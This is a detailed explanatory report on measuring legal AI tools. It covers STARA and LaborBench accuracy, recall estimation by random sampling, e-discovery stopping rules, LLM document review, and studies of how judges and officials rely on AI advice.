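General research tools did far worse than STARA at listing federal crimes. Google's Deep Research found 14% of the known provisions, Westlaw's survey tool 7% and OpenAI's Deep Research 4%. Westlaw's tool also listed 121 provisions that do not exist. Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes the difference mainly to method, since these products gather and summarise some relevant documents, while STARA classifies provisions in bulk and then assembles the results. Those tests date from early 2025, and a current AI agent could probably write and run a loop over every provision if someone asked it to. An office that uses one should find out whether it checked every provision or stopped when it had a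 plausible list.

### LaborBench

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance within a federal framework. About half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months updating a 200-page comparison of the states' rules. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the comparison's tables into a test called LaborBench, with the lawyers' entries as the reference answers. A typical question is whether a state allows claimants to have state income tax withheld from their benefits.

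Hariri and Ho used the test on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages that seem relevant to a question and an LLM answers from them. Their software split the state laws into overlapping pieces, picked the five closest to the question and gave the model the full sections containing them. On yes-or-no questions, average accuracy rose from 54% without passages to 66% with them, and the best combination of search method and model reached 72%.

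The fetched passages helped the models identify rules they had missed, raising recall from 52% to 81%. Precision rose less, from 45% to 57%. In a hand-checked sample of 30 answers, the right section was among the five passages 93% of the time, but the model cited it only 73% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that interpreting the law was harder than retrieving it. For example, Colorado law defines an employer partly by whether it employed someone on 20 days, each in a different week, and federal law uses nearly the same words. Google's Gemini interpreted the state threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks, and incorrectly treated them as different.

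All the models in that study came from 2024, and a current model would probably do considerably better with the same passages.

Afane and colleagues then ran STARA and two commercial survey tools on 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG (2025 average) | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
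| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the survey | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools are similarly accurate but would mislead an official in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool returned "yes" far too often. When asked whether Alaska can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it wrongly returned "yes" and cited four provisions, none of which gave that power. Lexis+ AI left out about seven in ten of the states that belonged on its lists, which is a less visible mistake.

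Some of Westlaw's errors may have come from its input box, which accepted only 300 characters. The other tools received an explanation of farm labour that was more than 1,500 characters long. In one of the two pairs of prompts printed in the study, the Westlaw version asks about gross misconduct instead of alcohol and drug rules. That may be a misprint, but if the researchers used that prompt, they did not test Westlaw fairly on that question.

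The results also depended on how many states each query covered. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

### Errors in the answer key

STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that the Labor Department's survey contradicted. The researchers read the statutes behind all of them and concluded that STARA was right in 135 cases, or 75%. They classed another 44 as errors of reasoning, many about expired provisions. In the other two, the tool had cited the wrong state's law.

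Many of the survey's gaps concerned when a state lets people keep overpaid benefits. For California, the survey listed only financial hardship as a ground, although the statute also covers some claimants who were not at fault and some whose employer had pressured them. An official who relied on the survey could have wrongly told these people that they had to repay.

The 92% is still generous. Several of the researchers had helped to build or test STARA, and they decided which disputed answers were right. They did not systematically recheck provisions that both the tool and the survey had missed. They also corrected only STARA's scores, so the fair comparison is its uncorrected 83% against the commercial tools' 58% and 64%. Fully correcting the commercial tools' scores might not have raised them much, since on three sample questions, 5 of Westlaw's 47 disputed answers and 3 of Lexis's 8 proved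 correct.

Some of STARA's 69 remaining misses occurred because the keyword filter excluded rules with unusual wording. Others involved rules outside the statutes, the only text STARA searched. Utah, Oregon and Nevada, for example, set their rules on part-time work in regulations or policy documents.

### Why a score does not carry over

STARA found 99.5% of the known sections that require reports to Congress, but 92.2% of the known reports in California. The question was much the same, but the definition, the comparison list and the legal code were all different. For the fifty-state search, the researchers also left out the step that adds definitions, cross-references and parent provisions, so the two percentages come from different versions of STARA.

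Scores can also vary between states when the subject and the tools stay the same. In the 2025 LaborBench study, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. Hariri and Ho found that retrieval tended to help less in populous states, but none of 2,970 other measures of state politics and institutions reliably predicted how much it helped. An office is therefore unlikely to be able to predict from general facts about its state how well a tool will perform on its laws.

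Some of the reasons lie in how governments publish their law. The US Code is available in a format that marks every level of its structure, but almost no state offers the same. Pennsylvania's Public School Code of 1949 is still binding but was never moved into the state's consolidated statutes, so a search of those statutes alone would miss it. Mississippi gives each of its hundreds of special license plates a separate section, while other codes put long lists of duties into one section.

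The legal question affects the tool's accuracy as much as the code does. Criminal provisions tend to use recognisable language about fines and imprisonment, which may be why even the simplest version of STARA found 99% of the known criminal provisions. States have no common wording for extending unemployment insurance to small charities, and that question was one of two that together produced 24 of STARA's 69 misses.

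Governments are using the results despite these differences. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered a review of outdated rules that draws on the fifty-state search, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026). New York's agencies can use the search's list as a starting point, but they can't use California's 92.2% to estimate how complete it is. To estimate that, they would need to test the tool on New York law, using their own definition of a report.

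## Estimating what the tool has missed

Surani and colleagues could score STARA against existing lists, but most offices that adopt a tool have no such lists. They plan to read the documents the tool flags and leave the much larger remainder unread.

Reading the flagged documents measures precision but not recall. Suppose a tool searches 100,000 documents and flags 8,000, of which 5,000 prove relevant. Its precision is 62.5% whether it missed 10 relevant documents or 10,000, but its recall would be 99.8% in the first case and 33% in the second.

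To tell these cases apart, somebody has to read a random sample of the 92,000 unflagged documents. Each of them must have the same chance of selection, because staff who pick the documents themselves, or take the newest, cannot scale up what they find. Suppose they draw 1,500 and find 3 relevant ones:

- Elusion rate: 3 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2%
- Missed documents: 0.2% × 92,000 = 184
- Recall: 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 184) = 96%

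Three is a small count, and another sample might easily have produced one or six. For 3 missed documents in a sample of 1,500, the exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.04% to 0.58%. That means between 38 and 538 missed documents in total, and a recall between 90% and 99%. An office should report the recall range along with the 96% estimate.

A sample with no relevant documents suggests that the elusion rate is low, but does not show that it is zero. If the true elusion rate is p, the chance of finding no relevant documents in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so finding none is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3/n. In the example, this gives the following limits.

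| Unflagged documents read, none relevant | Elusion rate could be up to | Missed documents could be up to | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,760 | 64% |
| 300 | 1% | 920 | 84% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 184 | 96% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 92 | 98% |

The last column is based on the tool having found 5,000 relevant documents. If it had found only 200, a sample of 1,500 with no relevant documents would be compatible with a recall of 52%.

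Some practitioners choose a sample size by habit. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among litigation specialists on samples of 2,399, which give a margin of error of 2% at 95% confidence. Two percent of 92,000 documents is 1,840. The real uncertainty is much smaller when few documents in the sample are relevant, but an office can know this only by calculating the confidence interval from its own results.

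### How litigation developed the check

In US litigation, each side has to hand over the documents relevant to the other's requests. Only the side that searches can open the documents it set aside, so the other side has good reason to demand a check. Much of the practice of checking developed around technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software learns from lawyers' decisions and ranks documents for disclosure.

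The New York magistrate judge Andrew Peck approved TAR in 2012 in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis*, apparently the first court decision to do so. In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale SA* (Peck, 2015), he declared that it was now "black letter law" that courts will permit TAR when the producing side wants it. The law firm BakerHostetler expected most readers to focus on that declaration. Ireland's High Court endorsed the method in 2015 and England's followed, according to Ropes & Gray's *English High Court Approves the Use of Predictive Coding* (2016).

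Under TAR 1.0, one of the two main protocols, lawyers finish training a model before applying it to the whole collection. Under the more common TAR 2.0, also called continuous active learning, training continues throughout the review. The two sides in an antitrust case against health insurers agreed on rules for both in their *Joint Progress Report* (2026). A party that uses TAR 1.0 must have an expert label 2,000 random documents that the model never trains on, and must keep training the model until it reaches 70% recall and 60% precision. A party that uses TAR 2.0 must keep reading until no more than 10–15% of the documents in the last three or four batches, which must total at least 1,000 documents, are relevant, and must then take a sample.

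For years, many parties using TAR 2.0 sampled only the documents nobody had read. This overlooks relevant documents that someone read and wrongly rejected. ACEDS illustrates the difference this makes with a hypothetical collection of five million documents.

| | Marked relevant by people | Marked irrelevant by people | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
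| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant in total | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

A party that samples only the last group will estimate its recall at 250,000 ÷ 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, the estimate is 225,000 ÷ 605,000, or 37%. The author advises plaintiffs, and an error rate of 40% among rejected documents is extreme. But the article also cites a 2024 study of real documents that compared the two methods. In one comparison, checking only the unread pile gave a recall of 94%, while the fuller check gave 65%. In another, the figures were 91% and 55%.

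The same correction applies to the 100,000 documents, where people read 8,000 flagged documents and rejected 3,000 of them. If an expert rereads 300 of the rejected documents and considers 15 relevant, the reviewers have lost about 150 more relevant documents, and the recall of the whole process falls from 96% to 94%.

The three-part sample comes from an antitrust case against chicken producers, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (Gilbert, 2018). Maura Grossman, the TAR researcher, wrote the protocol as the court's special master. It requires the party to mix all 3,000 sampled documents together and give them to an expert who does not know which group each came from, because someone who knows a document comes from the reject pile may expect it to be irrelevant. The order treats an estimated recall of 70–80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. The parties must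 also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or duplicate what the review found.

### Disputes over when to stop

The further reviewers read down a ranked list, the more it costs to find each relevant document, so the two sides tend to disagree about where to stop. In a 2025 case on insulin prices, the plaintiffs wanted the defendant, Express Scripts, to pause and test once successive batches contained 10% relevant documents or fewer. Express Scripts wanted to decide when to stop as the work went along. *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reports that the judge let Express Scripts choose its stopping point and accepted its commitment to aim for at least 70% recall. But she ordered it to sample the whole collection, as in the chicken case, not only the documents its own quality control had left out.

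A party can also go wrong by testing too often. Suppose a team draws 500 unread documents, stops if none is relevant, and otherwise reads more and draws again. If the true elusion rate is 0.2%, a sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing nothing relevant. If the extra reading barely changes that rate, the team has a 75% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that any rule of this type stops too early on average, because a lucky sample can end the review before it is complete.

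They propose fixing the test in advance. Before the review starts, somebody labels a random sample of the whole collection, and the team stops once it has reached a set number of the relevant documents in that sample. If the sample contains 50 relevant documents, the team has to reach 45 of them to be 95% confident of at least 80% recall, even though 40 would be 80% of the sample. With only 14 relevant documents it has to reach all 14, while with 457 it can stop at 380. A larger sample therefore takes more labelling at the start but often saves reading later. In the 100,000-document example, where about 5% are relevant, labelling 1,000 random documents would yield roughly 50 relevant ones.

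Lewis and colleagues count recall above the target as waste, partly because a litigant would rather not give its opponent more documents than it has to. An agency looking for people it has wrongly refused doesn't have that reason to stop at 80% recall.

### Language models on the same task

An LLM can apply the written instructions that lawyers already prepare for human readers, without being trained on examples. The law firm Redgrave compared such a tool, Relativity's aiR, with 24 people who used the same company's active-learning software. Both processed 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document counted as relevant only if it bore on compliance with federal requirements, so a mention of opioid sales was not enough. An expert then labelled 1,000 random documents without seeing either result and marked 73 as relevant. These figures come from *Results Are In*,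 an article on Relativity's website by Keeling, one of the study's authors.

| | Recall | Precision | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM tool | 88% | 29% | 18 |
| Active learning with 24 people | 64% | 39% | 1,123 |

The team had estimated its own recall at 100% because a sample of the documents its software had discarded contained no relevant ones. But most of the relevant documents the team missed were outside the set it sampled, because people had already read and wrongly rejected them.

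Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and dispute the comparison because the LLM's result included everything it had flagged, while the active learning result included only documents that people had accepted after reading. If both results are limited to documents the team accepted, recall is 60% for the LLM and 64% for active learning. If neither is, recall is 88% and 97%, but active learning reached 97% only after sending people 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection. A more informative result is that a cheaper method, trained on only 2,000 of the team's decisions, roughly matched the LLM.

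Cormack and Grossman developed that cheaper method, and Relativity sells the LLM tool, so both have an interest in the result. The study also covers only one case and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. Both accounts still support the view that an LLM can match a large team on a difficult question of relevance with a small fraction of the labour, but they do not establish that it beats older software.

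Courts have begun to accept LLMs on the same terms as TAR. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in the summer of 2026, LinkedIn ran 25 keyword searches and then used aiR to make the final relevance decisions, while people checked samples. According to DLA Piper (2026), the plaintiffs did not object to the use of aiR itself, but they did ask for its elusion estimates. The court refused because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, find the decision reassuring for firms that want to use such tools. It is less reassuring for opposing parties, because they must point to missing documents they cannot see before they can get an estimate of how many were missed.

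A sample of what aiR rejected would contain none of the documents that keyword searches had already removed. ACEDS points out that if searches find half the relevant documents and the tool finds 70% of those, the whole process has a recall of 35%. An office should draw its sample from all the documents discarded at any step.

### When lawyers disagree about relevance

All these figures depend on taking somebody's judgment as the truth. In the Redgrave study, the expert and the team both labelled the same 1,000 documents. For those documents, the shares that Cormack and Grossman report imply roughly the following:

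| | Team: relevant | Team: irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: relevant | 48 | 25 | 73 |
| Expert: irrelevant | 76 | 851 | 927 |
| Total | 124 | 876 | 1,000 |

They agreed on 899 documents, or 90%, but mostly because both rejected nearly everything. Cohen's kappa is a measure that removes the agreement two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

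The expert marked 7.3% of the documents as relevant and the team 12.4%. If each had picked documents at random at those rates, both would have chosen "relevant" for 0.073 × 0.124 = 0.9% of documents and "irrelevant" for 0.927 × 0.876 = 81.2%, a chance agreement of 82.1%. They actually agreed on 89.9%, so kappa is (0.899 − 0.821) ÷ (1 − 0.821), or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

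This disagreement limits measured recall. The team accepted only 48 of the expert's 73 relevant documents, so its recall could not have exceeded 66% even if the software had shown it every document in the collection. The team scored 64%, close to that maximum. If the team's labels had been the standard instead, the expert would have found 48 of the team's 124 relevant documents, a recall of 39%.

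The gap is not unusual. Cormack and Grossman also compare studies by overlap, which is the number of documents both people marked relevant divided by the number at least one of them did. Overlap was 0.32 here, and between 0.16 and 0.35 for professional reviewers in earlier work. When one archivist judged the same documents twice, the overlap between his own judgments was only 0.60 to 0.81.

The expert also changed some of his own labels. He later reread 151 documents that he had rejected and the LLM had flagged, this time with the LLM's reasons, and changed 10 to relevant. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, calculates that the expert's first reading had found at most 73 of 83 relevant documents, or 88%, the same as the tool's score. Cameron also objects that no second expert judged whether the 10 changes were corrections or the LLM's reasons had merely persuaded the first expert, and that nobody tested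 whether such reasons could lead him to reject documents he had accepted.

Disagreement between reviewers affects the estimate most when relevant documents are rare. If a second lawyer rejects one of the three relevant documents found in the sample of 1,500, the estimate of missed documents falls from 184 to 123; if the second lawyer adds two, it rises to 307. A reader who wrongly marks one irrelevant document in 500 as relevant would report three finds even if the pile contained none. Two people should therefore judge every find independently, which takes little time when there are only three. Both should also read some of the documents marked irrelevant, since a single reader's misses would otherwise go unnoticed. If they disagree because the criterion for relevance is vague, the office needs to settle it before quoting a recall figure, as the errors in LaborBench's answer key suggest.

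### Rare but grave misses

Recall counts every missed document equally. An office could find 96% of the relevant letters in its post and still miss the one from a family due to be evicted on Friday. Random sampling is also poor at detecting very rare misses. By the 3/n rule, an office would have to read about 30,000 unflagged documents and find no relevant ones to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. Even at that rate, 92,000 unflagged documents would include about nine misses.

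The office can decide which misses would be worst and sample more heavily from the categories where they could occur. Suppose 2,000 of the 92,000 unflagged documents concern evictions. A simple random sample of 1,500 would include about 33 of them. Even if the office found no misses among those 33, the miss rate for eviction documents could still be as high as 9%, or about 180 documents. If the office instead samples 600 eviction documents and 900 others, finding no misses among the 600 lowers that upper limit to about 10 documents. The estimate for the other 90,000 becomes less precise.

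The office then has to scale up each category separately. Say it finds 6 relevant documents among the 600 and 1 among the 900:

- Eviction files: 6 ÷ 600 × 2,000 = 20 missed
- Other files: 1 ÷ 900 × 90,000 = 100 missed

The estimated total is 120 missed files. Pooling the samples and multiplying 7 ÷ 1,500 by 92,000 would give 429, which is too high because eviction files are heavily over-represented in the pooled sample. With 20 probable misses in a category this serious, it makes sense to read the remaining 1,400 eviction files.

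Risky categories can also include documents that scored just below the threshold for a flag and documents the tool is likely to misread, such as poor scans, handwritten letters and texts in a minority language. But some of the sample should always come from outside the risky categories. A tool that fails to recognise an unusual eviction letter may also file it under the wrong subject and give it a very low score, so an office that samples only by the tool's own categories could miss the letter too.

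Research on when to stop screening is starting to use a similar idea. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) replaces the recall target with a comparison between the expected value of further finds and the cost of looking for them. This generally gave a better balance of benefit and cost than recall-based rules on patent searches and medical literature reviews, under the values the researchers assumed. An office that adopted it would have to assign a value to a missed eviction case, which is uncomfortable, but a flat 80% recall target already treats that case as equal to a missed complaint about a shop sign.

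## How far a tool's advice changes people's decisions

To learn how a tool's advice affects people's decisions, an office has to compare the decisions they make with the tool to those they make without it. Reading a sample of unflagged documents only shows what the tool missed.

### Measuring influence

For numerical decisions, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first judgment towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. It is undefined when the advice equals the first judgment, because that distance is then zero. Averages can also mislead. If three clerks in four ignore a suggestion and the fourth adopts it fully, the average weight is 0.25, even though nobody moved only part of the way.

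Researchers can calculate how much weight people give to advice only if they know the first judgment. Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, registered a typical design in which people with formal leadership responsibility answer a case, receive pre-written AI advice and may then revise their answer. A control group gets no AI advice. Committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice, so results from this design may not apply to an office where the advice arrives with the file.

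For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can count how often people switch to the tool's answer. Suppose reviewers at two offices each decide 200 cases without the tool, and the tool then disagrees with them on 40, correctly in 30 cases and incorrectly in 10.

| | Tool right, reviewer at first wrong | Tool wrong, reviewer at first right | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 30 | 10 | 40 |
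| Switches at office A | 18 (60%) | 4 (40%) | 22 (55%) |
| Switches at office B | 12 (40%) | 10 (100%) | 22 (55%) |

Reviewers at both offices switch to the tool's answer in 55% of disagreements. At office A, they correct 18 decisions by switching (appropriate reliance) and make 4 correct decisions wrong (over-reliance), a net gain of 14. At office B, the net gain is only 2, and reviewers adopt the tool's answer in every disagreement where the tool is wrong.

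Some studies report only how often people agree with the tool. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias this way. The problem with this measure is that people would often reach the same decision without seeing the recommendation. If a tool is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases, a reviewer working without it is right in 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 78% of cases (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15).

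### How bias and benefit can coexist

Suppose officials decide 85% of benefit claims correctly on their own. They get a tool that recommends granting or refusing each claim and is right 90% of the time. They accept 97% of its right advice and catch 40% of its wrong advice, so their accuracy is:

0.90 × 97% + 0.10 × 40% = 91.3%

That is better than the officials alone and slightly better than the tool alone. But the officials accept 60% of the wrong advice, even though they get only 15% of cases wrong unaided. The table breaks down 1,000 claims, assuming that the officials' unaided accuracy is the same whether the tool is right or wrong. It also includes results for a tool that is right only 80% of the time.

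| | Claims | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90% tool:** advice right | 900 | 765 | 873 | +108 |
| Advice wrong | 100 | 85 | 40 | −45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 913 | +63 |
| **80% tool:** advice right | 800 | 680 | 776 | +96 |
| Advice wrong | 200 | 170 | 80 | −90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 856 | +6 |

The 90% tool produces 63 more correct decisions overall, but over-reliance on it leads to wrong decisions for at least 45 claimants who would otherwise have received correct ones. The claimants who benefit are different people, so an office may still be held accountable for those wrong decisions.

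With the 80% tool, gains and losses nearly cancel out, and accuracy is 85.6%. If the officials catch fewer than 37% of that tool's errors, they do worse than they would without it. With the 90% tool, they would reach 87.3% accuracy even if they caught no errors. They would then do worse than the tool alone, because they would reject 27 pieces of correct advice per 1,000 claims. To do better than the tool alone, they have to catch more than 27% of its errors.

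The measured bias depends on the assumption behind the table. Cases that are hard for a tool are often hard for people too. If the officials alone would have correctly decided only 50 of the 100 cases that the 90% accurate tool got wrong, the net loss on those cases is 10 correct decisions instead of 45, while overall accuracy stays at 91.3%.

A tool that leads to 6 more correct decisions in every 1,000 could still do more harm than good if its errors are mostly wrongful refusals and the errors officials made without it were mostly small overpayments.

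### Advice from machines and advice from people

People may follow bad advice because it comes from a machine or simply because it is advice. Researchers can separate the two causes by giving everyone the same advice and changing only whether it is labelled as coming from a machine or a person.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran studies in the Netherlands in which participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In the first study, with 605 people, the algorithm's prediction had no more influence than the expert's, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

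The second study, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background and gave the same result. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

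A third study, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either, so the evidence for selective adherence comes from the general public. The study took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, but nobody knows how long such alertness lasts. An office can check for selective adherence by comparing how often its reviewers accept the same recommendation for different groups, since an overall acceptance rate would hide any difference.

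In *Why do experts miss AI's errors* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), teachers in Greece reviewed identical student work next to a deliberately wrong score, which was attributed to either an AI or a human. More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to PsyPost. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating when it was labelled as AI than when it was labelled as human. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

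The two results are compatible. The Dutch participants had the contradicting evidence in front of them, while the Greek teachers had to assess the work themselves to find the error. People may defer to a machine more when they have to find its errors themselves. This is only one possible explanation, because the experiments also differ in country, task and type of answer. Both experiments measure only how much more influence a machine's wrong score has than a colleague's, not its total influence.

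### Checking extracted facts against a document

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment closer to document triage. They showed 2,784 people in the United States tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and asked whether it was correct. Scope 3 is a category of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the statements themselves to control the errors. Each person checked ten statements, and the researchers scored the last seven. Four of those seven were wrong, so a person who accepted every statement would have scored 43%.

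Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a statement, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The extra work made people reject fewer statements, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct statements. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for personal characteristics and time spent. The researchers emphasise the missed errors in the abstract. This result would matter mainly to an office that worries more about missed errors than about wrong rejections.

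The type of error made a much larger difference.

| Error in the AI's statement | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that did not meet the written definition | 31% |

Anyone who compares the statement with the table can see the first two kinds of error. To catch the third, people had to understand the rules for what counted, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of participants recognized that one statement was technically correct, because this required knowing about two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity.

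This is worrying for legal work because many of a good legal tool's remaining mistakes are of the third kind. For example, STARA misread Michigan's law on sharing information as permission to deduct debts. A reviewer who compared its quotation with the statute would have found the right words in the right place, because the mistake was in the interpretation.

About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct statements. More than half of the statements they checked were wrong, which gave sceptical participants an advantage. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the same scepticism might reduce accuracy.

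The study's main weakness is that no group extracted the numbers without seeing AI statements, so there is no way to tell how many of the 69% who missed a definitional error would have made the same mistake alone. The participants were also online workers without special training, so a ministry's lawyers might do much better with definitions in their own field.

### AI assistants for judges and examiners

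The largest experiment with generative AI in courts took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant for trial judges. They randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first got the assistant and training in how to use it, the second got AI access and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training.

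The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 residents, compared with 22 in the EU, and that its judges have no support staff. Only about a quarter of these judges had ever used an LLM, and access alone led to little use. Judges with the specific training logged in an average of 56 times and sent 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts after the general training, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026).

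The quality of the judges' work was harder to measure because there were too many judgments for legal experts to read. The researchers instead had an LLM, GPT-5-mini, compare pairs of judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training. The model rated the later judgment better in 59% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Two experienced lawyers checked 90 pairs, and their choices matched the model's in 70.6% of them, nearly as often as they matched each other's (73%).

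That makes the model a reasonable substitute for a lawyer's general impression. But an LLM might prefer text that another LLM helped to write, and a well-organised judgment can still be based on a misread statute. The comparison also can't separate appropriate reliance from over-reliance, because there is no record of what each judge would have decided without the assistant. The trial is good evidence that trained judges will use such a tool, but much weaker evidence about how they respond when it is wrong.

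A smaller randomised trial, published in March 2026, tested an AI fact-finding assistant with examiners working on real historical cases. The assistant did not improve quality or efficiency compared with the control group, although the examiners liked it and the trial's results were much better than those in the original files. Without a control group, an office relying on staff opinions and a comparison with old files would have concluded that the tool worked.

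Most offices that adopt these assistants don't run trials. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) finds that the use of AI in the UK justice system is growing faster than independent evidence about its effects on the public. Judges in the courts and tribunals service already have access to Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant.

### Judges and risk scores

Researchers know much more about an older type of tool, the scores that many US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. Judges see the score, often with a recommendation, when they decide on bail or a sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review this research in *Man and Machine* (2026) and conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most.

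The best evidence comes from the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that combines nine factors, in some of these cases. They followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they were no better or worse at separating defendants who went on to reoffend from those who did not than they were without it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Judges in several studies often overrode the scores, so wholesale deference is unlikely. But a tool can influence many individual decisions even when a study finds no average effect. The 80% tool in the example above changes at least 186 decisions in 1,000 but improves accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. If the trial's two groups were about equal in size and roughly 30% of defendants reoffended, the margin of error would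 be around 4 points, too large for the trial to detect a 0.6-point change.

Less rigorous studies have found larger effects. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that courts locked up fewer people after introducing risk assessment, with an odds ratio of 0.63. That would lower a detention rate of 50% to 39%, which is substantial if real, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small. The effect is uncertain because more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts that introduce a score often change other policies at the same time.

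In laboratory experiments, advice also had a limited effect. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. If that figure includes cases where the algorithm agreed with them, it understates their willingness to switch when it disagreed. In another experiment, people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but clearly worse than the algorithm.

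Overriding a tool's score can make decisions better or worse. In a study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. They seem to have used additional information well, and were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or violent charges. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this predicted little about the defendants' conduct. In Virginia, when judges departed from a sentencing tool, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. This resembles selective adherence, because a judge may follow a tool's recommendation for one person but not for another who received the same recommendation.

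Virginia's tool also lost influence over time, which contradicts the common fear that officials gradually stop thinking for themselves. The judges may have learned that it was not very useful, or returned to old habits.

How an experiment allocates scores may also affect its result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who has a view of each case and sees a score for some of them. If the score agrees with the judge's view, the decision does not change. If it disagrees, the judge follows the score with a probability that depends on both the judge and the experiment's design. For example, a judge who sees scores for half of all cases might treat them differently from one who sees a score for every case, so an experiment that withholds half the scores could give a poor estimate of the effect of providing them all.

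### Why risk scores are an imperfect guide to document triage

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi exclude tools that search, classify or draft documents. Their findings are still relevant to a triage tool that recommends decisions, because an official using one also sees a file and a piece of advice. The findings are much less relevant to a tool that selects which documents the official sees.

A judge who receives a risk score also has the defendant's file and often the defendant in the courtroom, so ignoring the score takes no extra work. A reviewer has to read the document to ignore its summary, and has to find an unflagged item before disagreeing with the tool about it. The risk-score studies therefore provide almost no evidence about omission errors, in which a reviewer misses something because the tool did not flag it.

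Judges also know things that the score leaves out, such as whether a defendant seems to feel remorse. They may weigh aims other than preventing crime, such as punishing a serious offence, so a judge who departs from the score isn't necessarily wrong. By contrast, a tool that lists reporting duties uses the same statutes as the lawyer, and often more of them. If its answer on whether a section requires a report differs from the lawyer's, usually one of the answers is wrong.

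The tools also differ in accuracy. Studies of pretrial scores have found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the PSA trial, following the score's recommendations would have produced more errors than the judges' own decisions did. Judges who gave such advice little weight were acting reasonably. The best legal search tools are right far more often, at least about what they flag, so reviewers would have good reason to give them more weight.

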